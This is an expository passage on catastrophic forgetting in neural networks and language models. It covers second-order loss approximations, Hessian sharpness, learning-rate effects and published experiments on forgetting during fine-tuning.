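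A model can still forget when curvature is low if its weights move far enough. In the example, moving a distance of 1 along the flat axis raises the old loss by 0.5, as much as moving 0.1 along the steep axis.

Leaving out the gradient can also cause errors, especially for short moves, because the gradient term grows in proportion to the distance while the curvature term grows with its square. If the old loss slopes upward by 0.1 per unit of distance in the direction of travel, the slope adds 0.01 to the loss over a distance of 0.1. That is negligible next to a rise of 0.5, but it is twice the rise of 0.005 along the flat axis. The slope can also run downward, in which case fine-tuning may improve the old loss at first. Large language models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so anyone applying the formula to them should check that the gradient term is small.

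The loss on the new domain determines Δ but does not appear in the formula. The formula therefore does not measure how well the model learned the new domain, so a fair comparison of forgetting needs models that have learned it about equally well.

### Early experiments on sequences of tasks

In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues applied this argument to networks that learn several tasks in turn without access to data from earlier tasks. They hypothesized that networks in wider minima forget less. If so, ordinary training settings that widen minima should reduce forgetting without any special method.

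The experiment compared two sets of training settings. The "stable" one used a high initial learning rate that fell after each task, small batches, and dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step. The "plastic" one had no dropout or learning-rate decay. The tasks used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In Permuted MNIST, each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. In Rotated MNIST, each task rotates the images by a different angle. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units learned five such tasks, training on each for five epochs (passes through the data).

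On both benchmarks, the stable networks forgot less, had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues, and had weights that moved less from task to task. In a separate comparison across many combinations of settings, forgetting correlated strongly with the bound ½‖Δ‖²λ_max. All the networks in that comparison reached about 90% accuracy on the second task, so a failure to learn it doesn't explain why some forgot less.

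The stable settings changed both curvature and distance, so either could explain the result. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore trained networks on two Permuted MNIST tasks and chose the settings for each task separately. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Settings for first task | Settings for second task | Top eigenvalue after first task | Distance moved on second task | Forgetting of first task |
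|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 2.19 | 73.1 | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 2.21 | 174.4 | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 7.72 | 74.7 | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 7.73 | 178.4 | 19.37 |

The paper defines forgetting as a rise in loss, but the last column probably shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. Guessing at random among ten digits gives an average loss of only 2.3, so a rise of 19 would be extraordinary.

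The settings for the first task determined the curvature, and the settings for the second almost entirely determined the distance, so each factor can be examined with the other nearly constant. Plastic settings on the first task raised the top eigenvalue by a factor of 3.5. Forgetting rose by a factor of 7.7 when the second task used stable settings and 4.1 when it used plastic ones. Plastic settings on the second task raised the distance by a factor of 2.4. Forgetting rose by a factor of 3.0 when the first task used stable settings and 1.6 when it used plastic ones. Both curvature and distance seem to matter, and in this experiment the settings that changed curvature had the larger effect.

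The bound is less accurate at ranking the two mixed cases. It grows with the square of the distance, so multiplying the distance by 2.4 should raise it more than multiplying the curvature by 3.5. If the distances are plain lengths, as the paper labels them, the bound is higher for stable settings followed by plastic ones than for the reverse order. But measured forgetting was lower for stable settings followed by plastic ones (4.77) than for the reverse (12.45). The top eigenvalue cannot account for this because it leaves out the direction in which the weights moved and any change in curvature along the way.

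The experiment also can't separate the effects of learning rate, dropout and batch size, because all the settings changed together. In the two-task experiment, the stable networks had a dropout rate of 0.25, a learning rate that fell to 0.4 of its value after each task, and batches of 16. The plastic ones had batches of 256. Several of these settings could affect both factors in the formula:

- A high learning rate makes it more likely that training ends in a wide minimum, but it also makes each step longer. Mirzadeh and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword", which is why they start high and then lower it between tasks.
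- Dropout discourages high curvature. It also keeps the weights small, and they suggest that this leaves the solutions to successive tasks closer together.
- Small batches favour wide minima, but they also mean more updates for the same amount of data.

Flatness on the new task may also shorten the distance the weights move from the old solution. Suppose training stops once the new loss is within ε of its minimum. In a basin with curvature h, the loss reaches that level at a distance of √(2ε/h) from the minimum. With ε = 0.005, the weights must come within 0.01 of the minimum if the curvature is 100, but only within 0.1 if it is 1. Weights that approach a flat basin from the old solution can therefore stop sooner with the same new loss. This advantage disappears if training continues to the minimum.

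The stable settings also improved accuracy on longer sequences. After 20 tasks with one epoch each, average accuracy over all tasks was 80.1% on Permuted MNIST, compared with 44.4% for ordinary training. On Split CIFAR-100, which divides photographs in a hundred classes into tasks of five classes each, it was 59.9%, compared with 40.4%. The stable networks beat elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on all the benchmarks. EWC uses the second-order argument directly by estimating how sensitive the old task is to each weight and penalizing changes to the sensitive ones.

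These scores are good evidence that the settings reduce forgetting, but much weaker evidence that they do so through curvature. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the settings may also work in other ways. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) found that forgetting rises sharply when training changes a network's internal features more.

### When the curvature changes along the way

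The formula uses the Hessian at the old weights, so it assumes that the curvature stays about the same as the weights change. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) examined this assumption in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*. They took a network that had learned one task and trained one copy only on a second task and another copy on both tasks together. The jointly trained copy remembered the first task much better, so its path shows how a network can learn the second task without forgetting the first.

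When the comparison was extended to five tasks, the joint network ended up further from the first solution than the sequential one did, yet performed much better on the first task, so distance alone could not explain the difference. The loss between solutions was more informative, because the first task's loss stayed low along the straight line from the first solution to the joint one but rose along the line to the sequential one. A connection by a straight, low-loss path is called linear mode connectivity.

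Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether curvature explained the two paths by computing the 50 steepest eigenvectors of the first task's Hessian on Rotated MNIST. With five epochs of training per task, the sequential network moved largely within these steep directions. The joint network moved almost perpendicular to all of them. Both results match the formula's predictions.

With 20 epochs, however, both networks had moved almost perpendicular to the 50 steepest directions, and the sequential one still forgot a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that it had set out in a direction of low curvature but that the curvature had changed before it arrived. A simple loss with this property is

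L(w) = ½w² + 50w⁴.

At w = 0, the loss has a curvature of 1. If w moves by 0.1, the second-order approximation gives a rise of 0.005, and the true rise is 0.01. If w moves by 0.5, the approximation gives 0.125, but the true rise is 3.25, or 26 times as much.

The result with 20 epochs has another possible explanation. A network of this size has about 90,000 weights, so the 50 steepest directions leave out nearly all of the space. If the network moved far enough, modest curvature across many of the other directions could add up to a large rise in loss, even if the second-order formula was accurate. Measuring angles to a few eigenvectors cannot separate the two explanations, but comparing the predicted and observed rises in loss would.

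The follow-up also found conditions under which the low-loss paths disappeared. In one test, the networks learned MNIST and then Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added noise to the clothing images or randomly changed their labels, a barrier of higher loss appeared between the joint and sequential solutions, and it grew with the amount of corruption. On Split CIFAR-100, starting the joint training from different initial weights also produced a barrier. Fine-tuning always starts from the old weights, so it meets the condition of a shared starting point. Whether the old and new data share some structure depends on the domain, so the local argument is less secure when the two domains have little in common.

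Mirzadeh and colleagues used the finding to design a training method that keeps the loss low at several points along the lines between solutions. The method doesn't rely on the curvature at the starting point, but it requires some stored examples from earlier tasks. With one example per class per task, it reached 82.3% average accuracy after 20 Rotated MNIST tasks. A standard method that replays stored examples reached 69.2% with the same amount of memory.

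In a more recent master's thesis from the University of Waikato, *Structural Origins of Catastrophic Forgetting in Self-Supervised Continual Learning*, Huang (2026) tested the role of curvature in networks that learn from unlabelled images. Huang derived a bound in which forgetting depends on how strongly the weight update projects onto the directions where the old loss is most sensitive. The experiments used SwAV, which trains a network to assign different views of the same image to the same learned prototypes. The projection correlated with the severity of forgetting, as the bound would suggest, but a correlation can't show whether the bound predicts the right amount of forgetting.

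### Testing the prediction in language models

Watts and colleagues made that comparison in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They used models with about 60 million weights, pretrained on between 12 and 192 billion tokens of web text. Some were pretrained with the standard optimizer AdamW, a variant of Adam, and others with SAM. They then fine-tuned each model on StarCoder, a collection of source code, at many learning rates.

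For every run, they calculated ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the actual change in the weights and H is the Hessian of the web-text loss before fine-tuning. They added this to the original web-text loss to get a prediction they could compare with the measured loss after fine-tuning. This tests the full second-order formula, which is much more demanding than testing the top-eigenvalue bound because the formula uses the direction in which each model moved.

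The formula usually overestimated the loss. The error was small at low fine-tuning learning rates and grew as the learning rate increased, as one would expect from a local approximation, since higher rates tend to move the weights further. The fit also got worse with longer pretraining and was worse for AdamW than for SAM. Among AdamW models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, the fit was best for those with the highest peak learning rates during pretraining.

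One likely reason for the overestimates is that a parabola rises without limit, while the loss of a damaged language model tends to level off. These models choose from about 100,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 11.5. A simple loss that flattens out in a similar way is

L(w) = ln(1 + 50w²).

The loss has a curvature of 100 at w = 0. For a move of 0.1 from that point, the second-order approximation predicts a rise of 0.5, and the true rise is 0.41. For a move of 1, it predicts a rise of 50, but the true rise is only 3.9.

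The missing gradient term could also contribute to the error. If the web-text loss was still decreasing in the direction of fine-tuning, leaving out this term would make the prediction too high. The comparison doesn't show how much of the error comes from each source.

On Rotated MNIST after 20 epochs, by contrast, Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the loss had risen more than expected from the initial curvature. If they were right, the second-order formula can err in either direction, and the overestimates seen in the language-model experiments may not occur elsewhere.

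Watts and colleagues also measured directional curvature along the fine-tuning update at a single learning rate, 0.0004. It rose with the amount of pretraining, but with SAM it was lower throughout and rose more slowly. Higher peak learning rates during pretraining also lowered it. The models with lower directional curvature forgot less, and Watts and colleagues attribute this to flattening in the direction of fine-tuning, not to the weights moving a shorter distance.

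The first half of that explanation is well supported, but the second half needs more evidence. Directional curvature divides out the distance moved, so we can't tell from a low value whether the distance stayed the same or also fell. As the paper notes, the measurements also depend on both the pretrained model and its fine-tuning run. Two pretrained models can move in different directions when fine-tuned on the same code, so a difference in directional curvature may partly reflect a difference in direction.

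### What a loose upper bound can justify

Watts and colleagues treat the prediction as a rough upper bound on the loss after fine-tuning, because it was usually too high. A valid upper bound is useful when it is low. If forgetting cannot exceed 0.01, the old abilities are safe by that measure. A high bound is much less informative, because the actual forgetting could still be close to zero.

Comparing two models by their bounds is also risky. Suppose the bound on the rise in loss is 0.5 for model A and 2 for model B, but the actual rise is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Both bounds are correct, but model A, which has the lower bound, forgets four times as much.

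The same problem applies to training that lowers the bound. If an intervention reduced the bound from 2 to 0.5, actual forgetting could still increase from 0.1 to 0.4. Forgetting is certain to decrease only if the new bound is below the old amount of forgetting. Otherwise, forgetting has to be measured to show that the intervention helped, and the curvature argument may explain why it did.

Neither of the two bounds guarantees a limit on how much the loss will rise. The top-eigenvalue bound is a proven upper limit on the second-order term, but the loss can rise by more than that term. The bound of Watts and colleagues is empirical, observed in fine-tuning runs on one code data set with models of one size. It was also loosest for heavily pretrained AdamW models, whose greater tendency to forget is much of what the theory needs to explain.

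Even where the formula is accurate, it requires the actual change in the weights, which is known only after fine-tuning. By then, anyone with suitable test data can measure the forgetting directly. A forecast made before fine-tuning has to assume something about how the weights will change. Using the top eigenvalue amounts to assuming that they will move in the direction of highest curvature.

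## Why the direction of the weight change matters

Fine-tuning probably moves a model's weights in a direction somewhere between random and the steepest direction of the old loss. In a large network, the same weights can look extremely sharp along the steepest direction and almost perfectly flat along a random one. Forecasting forgetting therefore requires some idea of where the fine-tuning update lies between the two.

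### How one model can be flat and sharp at once

Suppose a model with a million weights has reached a minimum of its old loss, where the curvature is 1000 along one axis and 0.001 along each of the others. In the quadratic approximation, a step of length 1 along the steep axis raises the loss by ½ × 1000 = 500. (A real loss would level off long before that.) A step of the same length along any other axis raises the loss by 0.0005.

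A random step of length 1 has a small component along every axis. The squares of these components add up to 1, so each square averages one millionth. The average curvature along the step is then the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights:

(1000 + 999,999 × 0.001) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.002.

A random step raises the loss by half of that on average, about 0.001, so the worst step raises it 500,000 times as much. Trying many random steps would hardly reveal the danger, because only about one in 76,000 raises the loss by more than 0.01.

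If the steep axis had a curvature of 0.001 like all the others, the worst rise would fall from 500 to 0.0005, but the average rise in a random direction would only halve, from 0.001 to 0.0005. Random-direction measures, such as the Gaussian-noise proxy of Rofin and colleagues, can therefore miss most of a change like this.

An update can do a lot of damage even if it is nearly perpendicular to the steep axis. If 1% of its squared length lies along that axis, the angle between them is about 84 degrees, yet the loss still rises by about 5, or 5,000 times the average for a random direction. There is some reason to expect more overlap than chance would give, because code and web text pass through the same weights, and a change that strongly affects the outputs on one may well affect the outputs on the other. The amount of overlap in a real model has to be measured.

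### Basins in language models

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, compared directions in three language models with seven or eight billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They moved each model's weights along a straight line and scored the model at points along the way. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AdvBench (a safety test). They used three kinds of direction:

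- For a random direction, they drew Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation for every weight.
- For the worst-case direction, they used gradients to search for the change of a given length that raised the loss most.
- For a fine-tuning direction, they took the line from a model's original weights to its fine-tuned ones.

They rescaled the direction vectors to the same length so that a difference between two curves would reflect the direction of the weight change, not its size.

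The scores formed a basin along random directions. They hardly changed within a certain distance of the original weights, but beyond it the model rapidly lost all the abilities tested. Different random draws gave nearly the same curve. The basin was widest for MMLU. It was narrower for programming in the Llama and Qwen models, so noise that left general knowledge intact could damage coding. The safety basin was as wide as the MMLU basin in those two models but much narrower in the Mistral model.

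The basin also grew with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The same noise per weight makes a total change about eight times as long in the largest model as in the smallest, so the distance the models could tolerate grew even faster than the noise per weight they could tolerate.

The floor of the basin is flat partly because benchmarks count only whether the model's most likely answer is correct. If noise lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, that answer is still the most likely one, so the score doesn't change, but the loss on it rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Chen and colleagues found basins in benchmark scores between 0 and 1 but not in likelihood. A model in the middle of a basin may therefore not be at a flat point of its loss.

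Along the worst-case direction, every score had already collapsed at the smallest step plotted. The worst direction is therefore far more damaging than a random one, but the plots don't show by what factor.

The fine-tuning directions lay between these extremes. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B towards a later official version trained on similar data, the curve resembled the random one. When they moved it towards a copy fine-tuned for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses less like the original data, the basin was narrower and steeper. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning destroyed the model's abilities much faster.

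Unlike the worst-case search, which looks for weight changes that raise the old loss, ordinary fine-tuning lowers the new loss and raises the old one only when the same changes do both. The comparison doesn't show that unfamiliar data caused the narrower basin, because the amount of training and its settings also differed. The rescaling also extends each line to distances that the actual fine-tuning may never have covered, so the curves are better evidence about directions than about how much each model forgot.

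Even random directions can affect performance on some tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to large pretrained models and found many variants that did substantially better on one task, but the changes that helped one task most tended to hurt others. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search in 18 models, trying 300 random changes at several noise levels, keeping the 20 with the highest scores, and testing those on separate questions. On GSM8K, the search found improved variants of 12 models.

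These gains may have little to do with special places in weight space. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random amount to each token's output score, which matched the gains and sometimes exceeded them. The gains are therefore weak evidence for useful structure near the pretrained weights, though such structure may still exist.

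Tolerance of random noise does set some limit on the damage in every direction. Chen and colleagues apply an existing theorem to a benchmark with scores between 0 and 1. Let p be the model's average score when its weights carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d in any direction, the average score with the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

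where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They found that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated noise of σ = 0.003 on the safety test. With that σ and p = 0.9, moving a distance of 0.003 guarantees a score of at least 0.61, but moving 0.01 guarantees only 0.02.

In a model with seven billion weights, the noise has a total length of about 250. The guarantee covers changes only up to a length of about 0.01, some 25,000 times shorter than the random changes the model can tolerate. Fine-tuning can exceed that limit in its first step. One step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 can move each weight by about 0.00001, which adds up to a length of about 0.8 across the network. The guarantee also applies only to the model with noise in its weights, not to the original model.

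### How far a step can go before the old loss rises

Drawing a line to the fine-tuned weights requires a finished fine-tuning run. Kalra and colleagues devised a measure, critical sharpness, that needs only one update from the new data. They compute it by finding how large a training step can be before the loss rises. For the relative version, they take the step direction from one loss and find how large the step can be before a different loss rises.

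Let L₁ be the old loss, L₂ the new loss, and Δθ the update direction that the optimizer computes from L₂. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest η for which

L₁(θ − ηΔθ) > L₁(θ),

and relative critical sharpness is 2/η at that value. If it is low, the model can take a long step towards the new domain before the old loss exceeds its starting value.

The parabola approximation used for critical sharpness works here too. With g₁ and H₁ as the gradient and Hessian of the old loss, relative critical sharpness is approximately

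ΔθᵀH₁Δθ / Δθᵀg₁,

as long as the dot product Δθᵀg₁ is positive. It is positive if a step that lowers the new loss also goes downhill on the old one, so that the old loss falls at first and then regains its starting value.

Suppose the numerator is 100. If the dot product is 1, the relative critical learning rate is 0.02 and the sharpness is 100. If the dot product is 0.1, the relative critical learning rate falls to 0.002 and the sharpness rises to 1000, although the curvature hasn't changed.

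If the dot product is negative, the two losses are in gradient conflict, which means that following the direction that lowers the new loss raises the old one, however short the step is. The relative critical learning rate is therefore zero and the sharpness is infinite, even if the old loss has very little curvature. The search by Kalra and colleagues would return a huge number instead, because it stops after at most 40 halvings of the learning rate.

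The usual curvature argument for forgetting misses such conflict because it assumes that long training makes g₁ small and therefore drops the gradient term. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) gives a reason to check that assumption in language models. It multiplies the old and new gradients weight by weight. The product was negative for 50% to 75% of the weights, and the negative products outweighed the positive ones in total. For plain gradient descent, this means that the first small step on the new data would raise the old loss. The signs alone don't show how much the loss would rise over a whole fine-tuning run.

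Relative critical sharpness doesn't show how large a rise in the old loss becomes either, only where it begins. If the rise starts immediately, sharpness is infinite whether the update would raise the old loss by 0.0001 or by 1. At an exact minimum of the old loss, g₁ is zero, so any direction with positive curvature has infinite sharpness, however small the curvature. The measure therefore complements directional curvature but cannot replace it.

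### Mixing web text with mathematics

A common way to reduce forgetting is to mix some of the old data into the new. For plain gradient descent, a mixture with a share r of web text and 1 − r of mathematics gives the update r·g_web + (1 − r)·g_math. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.5, so that they conflict. The dot product of the update with the web gradient is

r − 0.5(1 − r) = 1.5r − 0.5,

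which is positive when r is above one third. The dot product with the mathematics gradient is 1 − 1.5r, which is positive when r is below two thirds. Any mixture between those limits lowers both losses at first, although the two gradients conflict.

Kalra and colleagues looked for such a balance in OLMo-2 7B, starting from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. They mixed DCLM, the web text from its pretraining, with the mathematics data from its next stage of training. For each mixture, they computed update directions without changing the weights and measured relative critical sharpness for several losses, including those on web text, mathematics, GSM8K and MMLU.

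When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the value for web text was about ten times the values for the other losses. Adding web text lowered most of the values, but those for mathematics, GSM8K and MMLU rose when the mixture was close to pure web text. The curves crossed at a web-text share of about 0.7. This share allows the largest step before any of the losses rises, and Kalra and colleagues took it as the predicted best mixture.

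They then trained the model on different mixtures at different constant learning rates, each for 16,000 steps, or about a billion tokens. GSM8K scores improved most outside the old basin, with little web text and a high learning rate. A run counts as outside the basin here if its learning rate is above the relative critical value, which is a different criterion from the one Chen and colleagues use for benchmark basins. MMLU scores were best inside the basin. A web-text share of about 0.6 with a learning rate of 3e-5 best balanced the two.

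This demonstration is useful but only weakly supports the prediction. The observed share of 0.6 is as close to 0.5 as it is to 0.7, and the recipe that OLMo-2's developers had already used contained 47% web text. The experiment therefore can't show that the measure beats an ordinary rule of thumb. The best balance also differs between users, depending on how much MMLU accuracy they would give up for a gain on GSM8K.

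Kalra and colleagues chose GSM8K because accuracy on it improves quickly. In the original training of OLMo-2, it rose from 25% to 58% within the first five billion tokens of the stage after pretraining. A domain that the model learns more slowly might need a different mixture. The measurement also describes only one step from the starting weights, whereas training took 16,000 steps, and both the gradients and the curvature can change during training.

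The experiment used one model and two benchmarks, and it shows that the calculation is practical at this scale and gave a sensible answer once. The model learned the most mathematics under different settings from those that best preserved its general knowledge, so there is a real conflict between learning and retention. It is still unknown whether the crossing point would also give a good mixture for source code or for another model. Kalra and colleagues repeated the measurement with the full data from OLMo-2's second stage, which also included academic papers, encyclopedia articles and questions with answers. The curves then crossed near 0.6, but the researchers left the training runs that would test this prediction to future work.

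### Sharpness belongs to a model and an update

A single sharpness value cannot rank models for every new domain if the domains move the weights in different directions. Suppose model A has a curvature of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, while model B has a curvature of 10 along both. Training on code moves either model 0.1 along the second axis, and training on music moves it 0.1 along the first. If both models start near a minimum of their original loss, that loss rises less for A than for B after training on code, but more after training on music.

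| Update | Rise in old loss, model A | Rise in old loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Music | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Model A has a larger top eigenvalue than model B. It forgets ten times as much as B after training on music, but only a tenth as much after training on code. The sharpness relevant to a new domain therefore depends on both the model and the weight change.

Changing the update can therefore reduce forgetting without altering the pretrained model. Han, Song and Park (2026) did this with one optimizer setting in *A Deafening Silence*. They traced forgetting to the output layer, particularly the weights for tokens absent from the new data. These weights usually have very small gradients, because training only lowers the tokens' already low probabilities. But Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant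 ε. For a steady gradient g and learning rate η, the step is roughly ηg/(g + ε).

If ε is 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻² and a gradient of 10⁻⁶ both produce nearly a full step of length η. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the larger gradient still produces a step of 0.99η, but the smaller one produces only 0.01η. Raising ε can therefore limit changes to the weights for absent tokens while the other weights continue to train.

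Han and colleagues raised ε only for the output layer in eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven settings where training was stable, this removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting, and the models learned the new data at least as well. Editing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%. Training started from the same base model with and without the change, so a difference in initial curvature cannot explain the result. But a larger ε shortens some weight changes and also alters the overall direction, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

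## How pretraining makes a language model sharper

A language model usually becomes sharper during pretraining, especially when the learning rate falls. Late checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) also tend to forget more during fine-tuning. It is hard to tell whether sharpness causes this, because late checkpoints have also been trained on more text and fit that text better.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

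The learning rate limits the sharpness of the minima that gradient descent can settle in. On the parabola ½hw², a step with learning rate η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηh, so the weight approaches the minimum only if the curvature h is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. If the curvature is 150, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer. If the curvature is 210, the factor is −1.1 and the distance from the minimum grows by 10% with every step. Halving the learning rate raises the limit to 400, and the weight then converges at both curvatures.

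On a parabola, a weight that starts to diverge never stops, because the curvature is the same everywhere. But the curvature of a neural network's loss varies, so diverging weights can reach a flatter region and settle there. For example, a small network with output w₁w₂x and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a minimum at (10, 0.1), where the top eigenvalue is about 100. This is too sharp for a learning rate of 0.03, for which the limit is about 67. If gradient descent starts nearby, at (10, 0.11), the error initially grows by roughly a factor of two with each step, and the loss climbs from 0.005 to more than 400. The weights then reach a flatter region and settle near (2.5, 0.4), where the top eigenvalue is about 6.

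Large networks usually reach the limit without diverging. Kalra and colleagues describe the typical course of training at a constant learning rate η. The top eigenvalue falls early on, then rises steadily in a phase called progressive sharpening. When it reaches about 2/η, it starts to oscillate around that value while training continues. Cohen and colleagues documented this behaviour in 2021 and named it the edge of stability.

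The limit explains why the top eigenvalue stops rising, but not why it rises. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so the eigenvalue can rise again if whatever drives it up is still present. For example, cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold.

Adam has a higher limit because it steps along a running average of gradients. Each new average is β times the old one plus 1 − β times the latest gradient. At the edge of stability, the weight flips between w and −w, so the gradient flips between hw and −hw and mostly cancels out in the average, which has size hw(1 − β)/(1 + β). Moving from w to −w takes a step of 2w, so the limit is the value of h for which

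ηhw(1 − β)/(1 + β) = 2w, or h = (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β).

With the common setting β = 0.9, Adam's limit is 19 times the limit for gradient descent. Weight decay of strength γ replaces 2/η with 2/η − γ, a negligible change at typical settings. Adam's limit applies to the Hessian rescaled by Adam's step sizes, and the top eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian has no fixed limit under Adam.

The derivation also assumes that every step uses the same loss, whereas language models are usually trained on a new batch at every step and on each text only once. Rofin and colleagues note that there is no definitive proof that language models behave in the same way. Kalra and colleagues provide some evidence from a language model with about 100 million weights, trained at three learning rates. Their warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the learning rate at the start, holds it constant for most of training, and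 lowers it at the end. The top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian fell during the warmup, stayed near the theoretical limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the learning rate decayed. Critical sharpness stayed somewhat below the limit.

### Sharpness in published checkpoints

Sharpening also happens in much larger models, such as OLMo-2 7B. Its developers pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually after warmup. They then trained it on another 50 billion tokens of more selective data, a stage called mid-training, while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pretraining, then rose for the rest of it. It also rose throughout mid-training, with similar results in three separate runs.

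These measurements can't separate the effect of a lower learning rate from the effect of more text, because both changed throughout. The cosine schedule would have reached a tenth of the peak learning rate after 5 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped it at 4 trillion, when the learning rate was about 19% of its peak. That drop alone would raise the stability limit about fivefold. Mid-training also used a new data mixture, and Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness on it, so the values from the two stages are not directly comparable.

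Models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule allow a better comparison, because they train on trillions of tokens before the learning rate starts to decay. Rofin and colleagues used their Gaussian-noise proxy to measure sharpness in checkpoints from five language models. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, used this kind of schedule. Their sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and increased greatly once it began to fall.

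For SmolLM3, the constant stage lasted about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 tokens per weight. A common rule of thumb is that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight, so SmolLM3 was trained for a very long time for its size. If more text were enough to sharpen a model, SmolLM3's sharpness should have risen during those 10 trillion tokens. But the proxy could have missed a rise confined to a few steep directions.

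### Worse results after longer pretraining

Springer and colleagues had already found that longer pretraining can make a fine-tuned model worse. They took checkpoints from three open models and fine-tuned each one separately:

| Model | Tokens seen by the last checkpoint |
|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3.1 trillion |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.9 trillion |
| LLM360-Amber, 7 billion weights | 1.3 trillion |

They fine-tuned the models on the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, a set of about 180,000 conversations, and on a random sample of 200,000 examples from TULU, a collection of instructions and responses. They also fine-tuned the models to handle images. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that performed best on the fine-tuning task.

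OLMo-1B kept improving throughout pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed no better after fine-tuning than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

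These losses are modest, but they occurred even though the extra pretraining had improved the model before fine-tuning. They appeared only in OLMo-1B, one of the three models. The other two, with seven billion weights each, showed no decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have trained long enough for the problem to appear.

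The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both more training text and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues addressed this in their small models, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise raised perplexity on web text more in models with longer pretraining. They call this progressive sensitivity.

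Fine-tuning the models with a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code and other data produced the same pattern. In the models with 30 million weights, how far the weights moved depended mainly on the fine-tuning learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pretraining. The extra forgetting therefore came from greater sensitivity to weight changes of about the same size.

Longer pretraining can lower a model's loss but increase the damage from fine-tuning, and the loss after fine-tuning depends on which effect is larger. Suppose longer pretraining lowers the loss before fine-tuning from 3.0 to 2.9 but increases the damage from 0.1 to 0.3. The loss after fine-tuning then rises from 3.1 to 3.2. If the damage had grown only to 0.15, the loss after fine-tuning would have fallen to 3.05.

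A lower fine-tuning learning rate can reduce the damage, but it may prevent the model from learning the new task well. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task, very long pretraining still worsened web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two of the classification tasks. For other tasks, this choice of learning rate avoided the problem.

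To explain why learning more can increase sensitivity, they analysed a network with two linear layers that learns independent features of the data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength a lowers the squared error by a². But the network represents the feature as a product of two weights, so noise in either one now causes an error. If each layer is a d × d matrix and the noise has variance s², the feature adds 2ds²a to the expected error. The net change is

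2ds²a − a² = a(2ds² − a).

If 2ds² is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy network's error by 0.8, but learning a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. The network learns weaker features later in training, so eventually each new feature raises the error. This happens even if the learning rate doesn't fall. The argument does rely on the network's simple structure, though, and real language models may not learn in such a tidy order.

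Greater curvature explains only part of the sensitivity that Springer and colleagues measured. They compared the second-order approximation with the actual loss of three models with 30 million weights, for random noise and for fine-tuning on news articles. The approximation was accurate for small changes but far too low for larger ones, whereas in the runs of Watts and colleagues it was usually too high. The models Springer and colleagues tested became more sensitive over a wider region than the Hessian describes.

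### Forgetting rises when the learning rate falls

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for 500 steps each on the same conversations. They kept the fine-tuning learning rate constant after a short warmup and measured how much accuracy the models lost on six general tests. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy. In SmolLM3, forgetting rose suddenly at the point in pretraining where the learning rate started to fall and sharpness started to rise. At that point, fine-tuning also began to change the model's internal representations more.

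This timing is good evidence that learning-rate decay matters, because SmolLM3 had already seen a huge amount of text without a similar rise in forgetting. It is weaker evidence that sharpness causes the forgetting, since decay can also change other properties of the model.

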